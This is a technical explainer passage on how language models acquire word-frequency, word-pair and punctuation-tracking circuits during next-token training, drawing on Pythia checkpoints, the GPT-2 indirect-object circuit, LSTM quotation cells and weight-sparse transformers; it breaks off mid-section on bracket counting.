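# How Distinct Algorithms Form Inside Language Models During Next-Token Training

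## What training changes in a network, and what a circuit is

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The only objective of pretraining, the long first phase of training, is to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works out how a network computes its outputs from its weights and internal activity. Researchers in this field keep finding components that do jobs nobody programmed, such as closing quotation marks or recalling capital cities.

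The claim is that training on one objective, predicting the next token, produces many separate procedures in the same weights, each with its own components and forming at its own time in training. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as a procedure and what counts as evidence of when and why one formed.

### The transformer in brief

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and that vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Leaving aside some rescaling between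 layers, its final value is a plain sum:

final stream = token vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

This matters for everything that follows, because the separate terms of a sum are things one can measure, delete or swap.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one to get a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what the head adds to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel,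 and their outputs are summed.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) associates MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, though the division of labour between components is loose. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one identifiable property of the text.

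After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which often has around 50,000 tokens. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

### One training step, with numbers

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the third token comes next in the text, the loss on this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, about 2.30 nats.

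In terms of the scores z, the loss is ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃) − z₃. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any score is that token's probability, and the −z₃ term subtracts 1 for the correct token only. The gradient on the scores is therefore the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
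| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient on the score | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Probability after a small step | 0.681 | 0.205 | 0.114 |

For the bottom row, each score moved by a tenth of its gradient, in the opposite direction. The loss drops to about 2.17. (Token 2 gains slightly although its score went down, because token 1 lost more.)

Training can change the scores only by changing the weights that produced them, and the chain rule of calculus shows how much each weight affects the loss. If the three rows of the output matrix are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the gradient on the final residual stream is 0.7u₁ + 0.2u₂ − 0.9u₃, so more of u₃ and less of u₁ in the stream would have lowered the loss. Because the stream is a sum, every head and MLP that wrote to this position, in every layer, receives this same gradient. Early components also receive gradients through the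 later components that read their output. A weight's gradient is the gradient at its output multiplied by the value of its input, so a weight whose input was zero on this example does not change.

Training corrects both what an attention head writes and where it attends. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two earlier positions, A and B. After passing through the output matrix, the value at A would add 1 to the score of token 3, and the value at B would add 1 to the score of token 1. Estimated from the gradient, A's value would change the loss by −0.9 and B's by 0.7, for an average of −0.1 under the current attention. The gradient on each attention score is the attention weight times the difference from that average: 0.5 × (−0.9 + 0.1) = −0.4 for A, and 0.4 for B. A step against the gradient therefore raises the attention to A and lowers the attention to B. It does this by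 shifting the query and key matrices slightly, so that similar queries match keys like A's better next time. The gradient also flows back to position A and the heads and MLPs that operated there, so these components can learn to prepare information that only becomes useful ten words later.

These effects are small on a single example, but they add up over training when they recur. Each training step averages the gradient over a large batch of text, so a push from one odd sentence nearly vanishes, while a push that recurs across thousands of sentences survives and the next step adds to it. The pushes also reinforce each other. The gradient on what a head copies from A is proportional to how much the head attends to A, so the head learns what to copy faster as its attention to A grows. A more useful copy then increases that attention further. The process slows only as the probability of the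 correct token approaches 1 and the error shrinks towards zero. A mechanism that helps in many different sentences gets pushes from all of them, which is a reason to expect general procedures to form, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because memorised word combinations get pushes too.

### The Pythia checkpoints

Much of what researchers know about how circuits change during training comes from one family of models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. For each version of the Pile, all eight models were trained on the same data in the same order.

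Each Pythia training step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A full run takes 143,000 steps and covers 299,892,736,000 tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

The spacing of the Pythia checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can time a change. There is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, a stretch of about a billion tokens, and later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Anything that forms within one of these gaps looks like a sudden jump, even if it formed gradually. Finding out whether a change was sudden often requires a new training run with more frequent checkpoints, which has mostly been practical for small models. The Pythia models are themselves small by today's standards.

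### What a circuit is, and how to test one

One can draw a transformer's computation as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. Under the stricter definition used in experiments, a circuit is a small set of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the model is disabled or corrupted.

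*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

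A model could do this task by finding the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that match these steps fairly well. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. At the end of the sentence, another group attends to the second "John" and sends a signal that steers later heads away from that name. The last group, the "name movers", attends mostly to "Mary" and copies her name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads, including supporting ones.

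Researchers find such heads with two kinds of experiment. One is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on a typical nonzero output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes the information that one name appeared twice.

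Patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from another input. For the sentence about Mary and John, researchers write a corrupted version in which Alice gives the drink. No name occurs twice in this version, so nothing rules out John. They run the model on both sentences, then rerun the original with one component's activity taken from the corrupted version. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, that component was carrying information used for the task. Path patching refines this method by making the swap along only one route, such as from one head to the queries of another, so it tests an edge of the graph rather than a node.

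Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit running on its own matches the whole model. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

That figure doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a reduced version with several groups of heads left out came even closer to the full model, within 0.1. And when the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup heads, took over the copying. The team therefore used two more criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same parts, and minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. The circuit did well on minimality. It passed the completeness test when the team removed heads at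 random or by group, but a deliberate search found combinations whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09 logits.

The MLPs also stayed in place throughout, and ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore a good but partial account of the task, since much of the rest of the network was still running. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour, and some researchers doubt that circuits are separate parts at all.

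### Algorithms and lookup tables

A circuit can be faithful whether it implements a lookup table or an algorithm. A lookup table stores an answer for each combination of tokens that was common in training. An algorithm uses a relation between tokens, such as one repeating another, so it also works for tokens that never appeared together in training.

Transformers contain both. Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs is essentially a set of tables. Its heads store patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", in which an earlier word and the current word together raise the probability of the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of what one head copies would have 2.5 billion entries if written out in full. A head stores where to attend separately from what to output, so a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay"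 must also wrongly promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Adding a second layer let the model do something that a table of common token combinations cannot. The team fed it a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of English can't help. Certain heads in the second layer still picked out the token that had followed the current one last time. The team named these induction heads.

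Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the heads that detect a repeated name and found that these heads also attend to earlier copies of random tokens. The procedure is still narrow. When the team added a sentence in the middle that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23% of cases, roughly as expected from a mechanism that drops repeated names and does not track who is giving what to whom.

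The line between a general rule and a stored table is not sharp. Most heads in the one-layer model copy, meaning they raise the probability of whatever token they attend to, which is a general rule. But they attend only to tokens that plausibly follow the current word, and a stored table determines which tokens those are.

### Evidence about how circuits form

Finding a circuit in a finished model doesn't show when the circuit formed or whether its formation caused the ability. Researchers use three kinds of evidence to study these questions, and some are much stronger than others.

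The weakest evidence that a component produces an ability is that both appear at the same point in training. Checking this means measuring both at every checkpoint, which is easy and works on any model with published checkpoints. But a great deal changes at once early in training, so two things that arise between the same pair of checkpoints may be unrelated. Timing is better for ruling out explanations, since a head that develops after an ability cannot have originally produced it.

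Ablation and patching in a finished model are stronger because they establish what the model's output depends on, though only for that model. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head at the end of training can show that the ability depends on the head now, but not that the ability arose because the head formed.

The gap between those two statements can be wide. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the task with Mary and John through the Pythia checkpoints. At step 2,000 the 160-million-parameter model prefers the correct name only 31.7% of the time, which is below chance. Its general loss doesn't reveal this problem, falling steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. They then patched the residual stream at the second "John" with activity from the twin prompt about Alice. The patch helped at step 2,000, raising the average logit difference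 from −0.753 to +0.200, but it hurt the finished model, lowering the difference from +3.790 to −0.333.

Random noise of the same magnitude had almost exactly the same effects, so the effects come from losing the information at the second "John", not from gaining Alice's name. The head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that position less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would have described a working circuit and missed that the same position had earlier pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

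Dahiya and Blondin closed part of the gap by patching an early checkpoint as well as the finished model. They also moved the finished head's weights into the early model, which recovered 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size. The finished head therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement, although training might have produced the improvement another way without it.

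The only direct way to test what in training produces an ability is to intervene on training itself. Researchers change the data, the architecture or some of the weights while the model is learning, and see whether the ability appears earlier, later or not at all. For instance, Biderman and colleagues retrained a model from a late checkpoint on text with most pronouns made feminine, which lowered its scores on a test of gender bias. This result links the model's behaviour to its training data, but not yet to a circuit.

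Clamping shows how one part of a circuit develops during training by holding the other parts fixed in their finished state throughout. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compared this with the more common method, a progress measure, which lets training run normally and puts in the finished parts only when evaluating saved checkpoints. In a toy model, clamping gave the clearer result because the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve, which showed how quickly the remaining part was learning.

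Such experiments take a lot of compute, so most of them use small or artificial models. Their results are also hard to interpret. If an ability disappears when researchers block a component during training, the change may have damaged something else that the ability needed. If the ability survives, the network may have developed a substitute, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small stand in for the name movers. The blocked component could still produce the ability in ordinary training.

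## Word frequencies and word pairs, learned first

Before training, a language model's weights are random and its output is close to a uniform guess. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess gives a loss of ln(50,257), about 10.8 nats, on every token. The model first lowers this loss by learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, before it has any circuit that uses distant context.

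Word frequencies and word pairs are both n-gram statistics. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, using counts from the training text. A unigram model ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses only the last token read. Each amount of context has a loss floor, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach with that much information.

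### Loss floors in a small corpus

Suppose a corpus consists entirely of sentences like "the cat saw the dog ." in which each noun is "cat", "dog", "horse" or "fox". All 16 combinations are equally common and come in random order. The vocabulary has seven tokens, which are "the", "saw", the full stop and the four nouns. The token "the" makes up a third of the text, "saw" and the full stop a sixth each, and each noun a twelfth.

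A uniform guess has a loss of ln 7, or 1.95 nats. A model that has learned the word frequencies has a loss of ln 3 on each "the", ln 6 on "saw" or a full stop, and ln 12 on a noun. Each of these three groups makes up a third of the text, so the average loss is (ln 3 + ln 6 + ln 12)/3 = 1.79 nats.

Learning word pairs lowers the loss much more. After "saw" or a full stop, the next token is always "the", so the loss is zero. After "the", four nouns are equally likely, and after a noun, "saw" and a full stop are equally likely. The average loss is (ln 4 + ln 2)/3 = 0.69 nats.

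| What the model uses | Loss floor (nats) | Probability of a full stop | Full stops in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 1/7 everywhere | 1 in 6 |
| Frequencies | 1.79 | 1/6 everywhere | 1 in 6 |
| Current token | 0.69 | 1/2 after any noun | 1 in 2 |
| Last three tokens | 0.46 | 1 after the second noun | All |

The third column shows the probabilities at each position of the real text, and the last shows how many full stops sampled from those probabilities would be correct. A model that uses only word frequencies produces the right number of full stops, but puts five out of six in the wrong place. A model that uses word pairs also produces the right number, but half of its full stops cut a sentence off after "the cat". A second token of context doesn't help, because "the cat" comes before both "saw" and the full stop. A third token is enough, because "saw the cat" ends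 a sentence and ". the cat" starts one. The remaining 0.46 nats come from the choice of noun, which can't be predicted from any context.

Real vocabularies are far larger and more uneven, so learning the frequencies lowers the loss more. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) calculated the entropy of the Pile's unigram and bigram statistics, which is the lowest loss a model can reach using only those statistics. It was 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams, so knowing the current token removes about 29% of the uncertainty that remains when only token frequencies are known.

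One can also split a pair statistic into a frequency and a correction:

log p(next | current) = log p(next) + PMI(next; current)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the current token raises or lowers the probability of the next. In the invented corpus, a noun raises the full stop's probability from 1/6 to 1/2, a PMI of ln 3. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used this split between frequency and PMI to test what two models represent internally. Regressions on the models' activations recovered a token's frequency more accurately than any other n-gram quantity, and recovered PMI alone much less accurately.

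### What the checkpoints show

Pythia's outputs go through these stages quickly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Outputs stayed near uniform until about step 16, or 34 million tokens, and had moved close to the unigram distribution by about step 256, or 540 million tokens. The runs also became more alike between those steps. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, although the loss kept falling in all of them. This may be because the runs all had the same word frequencies to learn, but models can apparently start using context in several ways.

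The frequency stage is easy to see in generated text. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens these models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". These samples exaggerate differences in the models' probabilities, because at the sampling temperature of 0.3, a token twice as probable as another is about ten times as likely to appear. The models' probabilities were closest to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and later came closest to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

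A model's predictions can correlate with n-gram predictions even if the model also relies on other information. Belrose and colleagues tested more directly whether Pythia models rely only on n-gram statistics. They generated text from n-gram models of the Pile and measured the Pythia models' loss on it at each checkpoint. Text generated from word pairs has realistic pairs but no structure beyond them, so a model that relies only on pairs should do well on it, while a model that has also learned longer patterns should do worse.

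The Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, followed this pattern. Their loss on artificial unigram and bigram text reached a low between steps 64 and 256, first for unigrams and then for bigrams, and rose until about step 1,024. By then the models were relying on longer patterns that the artificial text lacked. The loss later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer a passage's statistics from the passage itself.

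Language models with other architectures learn in the same order as transformers. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learn unigrams first and then bigrams. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to 1,418 combinations of model, random seed and checkpoint, including two newer alternatives to the transformer, Mamba and RWKV. All the models moved towards longer n-grams in the same order, which suggests that the order comes from the prediction task and the data.

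The timing is less consistent. Chang and colleagues' models matched unigram frequencies best after about 33 million tokens, far earlier than Pythia did. These runs used different batch sizes and learning rates, so the frequency stage does not occur at a fixed number of steps or tokens.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the peak of the frequency stage, these explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but after the first steps it never dropped below half. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than 5-gram counts justified. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found a direction in trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that encodes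 token frequencies. In Pythia, it was absent before training and formed within a few thousand steps. Models evidently retain what they learn about word frequencies early in training and add to it.

### The weights that carry word pairs

A model can predict from word pairs without attending to earlier positions, because the residual stream starts with the current token's vector. An MLP can turn this vector into one that promotes likely next tokens. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searched trained GPT-2 and Pythia models for the weights that do this.

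They froze each model's weights and trained a mask that kept some and set the rest to zero. The training rewarded masks that reproduced bigram predictions with few weights. The mask did not cover the token vectors, the output matrix or the weights that rescale the stream between layers. The match to bigram predictions stopped improving once the mask kept about 10 million weights, regardless of the model's size. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, keeping 0.17% of the maskable weights gave a correlation of 0.959 with bigram losses, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

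Most of the selected weights were in MLPs, with the largest concentration in the first layer. This fits with Chang and Bergen's measurements in GPT-2 large of how far the stream would have to rotate to match its final state, from which the model predicts the next token. The first layer alone cut the typical angle from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

This kind of search can also create what it is meant to find, because choosing among millions of weights is a form of training. Masks reached fairly high correlations even in untrained networks, especially when the networks were given token vectors and an output matrix from a trained model. The ablation results are better evidence. Removing the selected weights from a trained model greatly increased its loss, while removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. Without the bigram weights, the models repeated a single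 common token, much as a model does early in training.

The subnetwork also shows learning that is not visible in the model's outputs. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the subnetwork matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to them. Bigram prediction was still improving within the model while other components increasingly determined its output. It later became spread across more weights, and the correlation reached by the best 500,000 weights fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reused these weights for more complex predictions.

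### Learning the output matrix

The output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, starts out random like the other weights. It turns the final residual stream h into a score for each token, so the gradient on a token's row is the token's probability times h, minus h if the token is correct. In the three-token example from the previous section, a training step moves the correct token's row towards h with a strength of 0.9, and the other two rows away from h with strengths of 0.7 and 0.2.

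Early in training, the part of h that is the same at every position has a large influence. Common tokens are the correct next token more often than a uniform guess predicts, so on balance their rows move towards this shared part, while the rows of rare tokens move away from it. This would produce a single direction for frequency, like the one found in finished models.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the output matrix through training with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once. In three Pythia models, the matrix's rows reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, also became recognisable in the rows around this time. In the 160-million-parameter model, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000 for 33 of the 35 categories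 tested.

A model may have information in its residual stream that its output matrix cannot yet express, which complicates the n-gram timeline. He and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are". At step 512, a simple classifier trained on the final residual stream identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. Outputs that look like n-gram predictions therefore don't show that the layers underneath have learned only n-grams.

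The output matrix's learning rate causes some of this lag. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in this rate. After 270 million tokens, the model with four times the normal rate had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the model with the normal rate. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The team trained only one model per setting. The matrix also holds about 42% of the parameters in models this small, so the effect may be weaker in large ones.

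### Why simple statistics come first

The model learns word frequencies first because nearly every example pushes the weights in the same direction. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an untrained model gives the full stop a probability of about 0.00002 at every position. If full stops make up 4% of the text, the average gradient on the full stop's score is 0.00002 − 0.04, or about −0.04, in almost every batch. The model can correct this error by adding the same vector to the stream at every position.

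Once the frequencies are right, this average falls to zero. In the invented corpus, the model now gives the full stop a probability of 1/6 everywhere. The true rate after a noun is 1/2, so the average gradient there is −1/3. A full stop never follows any other token, so the gradient at those positions is +1/6. Nouns fill a third of the positions, so these gradients cancel for a component that writes the same vector everywhere. They don't cancel for a component that responds to the current token, such as the first MLP, so it can learn pairs. But each noun supplies only a quarter of the push towards a full stop, so each pair has a weaker signal than the frequencies had.

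Once the model has learned the pairs, the gradients after a noun are −1/2 at the end of a sentence and +1/2 in the middle. These cancel for every component that has access only to the current token. Lowering the loss further requires an attention head that brings information about "saw" forward and later weights that use it. Each helps little without the other, so the gradients for both are weak at first.

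Belrose and colleagues give a more general argument. They write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistic in the data, and show that for text these statistics are n-gram frequencies. The term of order k is divided by k!, which grows quickly, so low-order statistics affect the loss most if the loss function is reasonably smooth at the start of training. The same reasoning applies to images. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) had found that image classifiers use averages and simple correlations before more complex patterns.

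The argument is a motivation rather than a proof, and the factorials don't explain why models learn neighbouring pairs before distant ones, since two tokens ten positions apart also form a second-order statistic. The architecture explains this order, because the current token is already in the residual stream, while attention has to bring in information about a distant one.

### Rare pairs and other exceptions

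The order in which a model learns patterns depends on their frequency as well as their simplicity, so it does not learn all word pairs before any longer pattern. A pair that occurs once in a million tokens is as simple as any other, but in the runs of Chang and colleagues, which used about 33,000 tokens per step, it would appear only about once every 30 steps. A longer phrase that occurs more often can easily get a stronger training signal.

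Chang and colleagues measured when each of a million predictions improved. The frequency of the correct token explained 76% of the variation, and adding its 5-gram probability explained only another 0.1%. The 0.1% figure is misleading because some of the predictions that seemed to improve earliest were never really learned. Among 122 predictions that had very low 5-gram probabilities and seemed to improve very early, 89% were at their best within the first 1,000 steps and then got substantially worse. Of these, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. Their brief improvement probably came from the stage when the model was learning word frequencies.

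Fehlauer and colleagues found that separately trained models agreed less about rare tokens at the end of training than before it began, while their predictions for common tokens stayed similar. The n-gram stages mainly describe common words, which dominate any average over text.

Michaelov and colleagues found that within the first 10 to 100 training steps, models began to favour words similar in meaning to their context, even when the analysis accounted for frequency and 5-gram probability. This could reflect an early use of distant words, but the similarity score averages over the whole context, including the current token, so it can't distinguish the influence of distant words from that of the current token.

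Grammar learning also overlaps with the frequency stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms had begun to rise by about 100 million tokens (step 48), while the outputs were still approaching the unigram distribution. Pair statistics could account for much of this, since "love" is more often followed by a plural, and "book" without an article before it is rarely followed by a full stop.

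## Circuits for closing quotations, brackets and sentences

To place a closing quotation mark correctly, a model has to track whether a quotation is open, and the opening mark may be hundreds of tokens back. Word frequencies are not enough for this. Longer n-grams aren't either, because some quotations will always be longer than the n-gram.

The closing mark also depends on the type of the opening one. A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and any single quotes in between are ordinary characters. Brackets are harder because they nest. After `( [ ( )`, the only closing bracket that fits is `]`, since the inner round pair is complete and the square bracket is the most recent one still open.

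Counting the open brackets is enough to close them correctly if there is only one kind, but with several kinds their order matters too. If there are four kinds and three brackets are open, there are 4³ = 64 possibilities, each needing a different sequence of closing brackets. The textbook solution is to keep a list called a stack. Each opening bracket adds its type to the list, and each closing bracket removes the latest entry. Computer scientists call the set of correctly nested bracket strings a Dyck language.

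Ordinary prose has similar dependencies, such as "both … and" and "neither … nor". *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) grouped these pairs with brackets and quotation marks.

### A quotation cell in a recurrent network

Karpathy (2015) gave an early description of a network learning punctuation in the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Karpathy trained an LSTM on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and printed samples during training. After 100 training steps, the samples were jumbles of letters and spaces. By step 300 they had quotation marks and full stops, but hardly any real words. Quoted speech with question marks and exclamation marks appeared by step 1,200, and most words and names were spelled properly by about step 2,000. Karpathy's networks read single characters, so they had to learn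 everything from scratch, as Thomas (2025) points out in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*.

Samples can't show whether a network keeps track of open quotations, because nearby characters often make a quotation mark likely. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) looked inside LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code.

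An LSTM has memory cells, each holding a number that the network updates at every character:

new value = f × old value + i × g

Here f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and g is a candidate value between −1 and 1. A cell could track quotations by storing a 1 at an opening mark (f = 0, i = 1, g = 1), keeping it through ordinary characters (f = 1, i = 0) and erasing it at a closing mark (f = 0, i = 0). The gates also depend on the network's previous state, so the same character can act as an opening mark outside a quotation and as a closing mark inside one.

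Weights that track whether a quotation or bracket is open are easy to write by hand, but it was less clear that training on real text would produce them. Karpathy and colleagues coloured passages by the activity of single cells and found one that was active only inside quotations. Other cells tracked the length of a line or the depth of indentation in code.

The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the gradient reached back only 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. One would expect this of an algorithm rather than a table of memorised strings. But the only evidence that the network used the cell is that its activity visibly matched the quotations. The team did not remove the cell to test whether the network became worse at closing them.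 *LSTMVis* (2016) reported similar evidence for brackets. In an LSTM trained on an artificial language with up to four levels of parentheses, several hidden states seemed to follow the nesting level.

A behavioural test gives better evidence that the network used distant marks. Karpathy and colleagues measured the probability their LSTM gave to each closing brace in the Linux code, and compared it with that of a model that saw only the last 20 characters. When the opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM did only slightly better. At longer distances, the 20-character model could only make a constant guess, while the LSTM's advantage increased until the braces were about 60 characters apart and then slowly declined.

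The LSTM's predictions over the first three passes through the data were most similar to those of a network given one character, then to those of networks given two, three and four, much like the n-gram stages of later models. Size also helped mainly with short dependencies. A network with 26 times as many parameters made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text, but a model using only the last nine characters could have avoided 81% of the errors that the larger network eliminated.

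### Closing a string in a weight-sparse transformer

To close a quotation, a transformer has to use attention to look back and retrieve the type of the opening mark, because it has no cell that carries a value from one position to the next. In ordinary transformers, this process is hard to trace neuron by neuron because nearly every neuron connects to the whole residual stream and responds to several unrelated things.

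In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and gave them a separate table for word pairs, so that the few remaining weights didn't have to store those pairs.

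The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one of them, the model has to close a string with `")` or `')`, depending on whether it opened with `("` or `('`. The circuit for this task has two steps:

1. The first MLP reads the opening token. One of its neurons, the quote detector, is positive for both `("` and `('`. Another, the quote-type neuron, is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
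2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening token wherever that is. It copies the type to the current position, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

An example with invented numbers shows why the distance back to the opening quote matters little. Suppose the opening token gets an attention score of 6 and 19 other tokens get 0. After the softmax, the opening token gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or 0.96. If its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.96 or −0.96. Suppose the model adds three times this output to the score of `")` and subtracts the same amount from the score of `')`. The scores then differ by about 5.7 logits, which gives the correct token a probability of 99.7%. With 200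 other tokens instead of 19, the weight on the opening token drops to 0.67, but the correct token still gets a probability of 98%.

Where a head attends is separate from what it outputs. This separation caused errors like "keep … in bay" in one-layer models, but it is useful here because the head should attend to both kinds of opening quote in the same way, and only the value it copies should differ.

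One of the channels the head writes to resembles Karpathy's quotation cell. Across ordinary training text, its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The transformer recomputes this signal at each position by attending to earlier tokens, whereas the LSTM stored it. Gao and colleagues say that they picked this example because it was clean, and that other parts of their circuits also respond to unrelated things.

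### Circuit size and tests

The complete string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a residual stream channel that a component reads from or writes to, and each edge is one nonzero weight. These units are far smaller than the 26 parts of the circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small, each of which was a whole attention head.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues trained a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the loss on the task at 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They fixed every deleted node at its average value over the training text. The remaining nodes could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was also necessary. In an ordinary model with the same general loss, the circuits for these tasks were about 16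 times larger on average.

This test sets a weaker standard than the word "sufficient" suggests. After pruning, the team rescaled and shifted the circuit's final scores, which can hide poor calibration. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. If a neuron represents only "double quote", replacing its activity on one double quote with its activity on any other shouldn't harm the model's performance. The circuits passed this kind of test on some tasks but not all.

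The task also covers only part of closing a quotation. It starts at a point where the string has to end, so the circuit explains how the model picks the type of mark, but not how it recognises that the string is over.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if the end of an inner list is also the end of the outer one. A programmer would add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found does something cruder:

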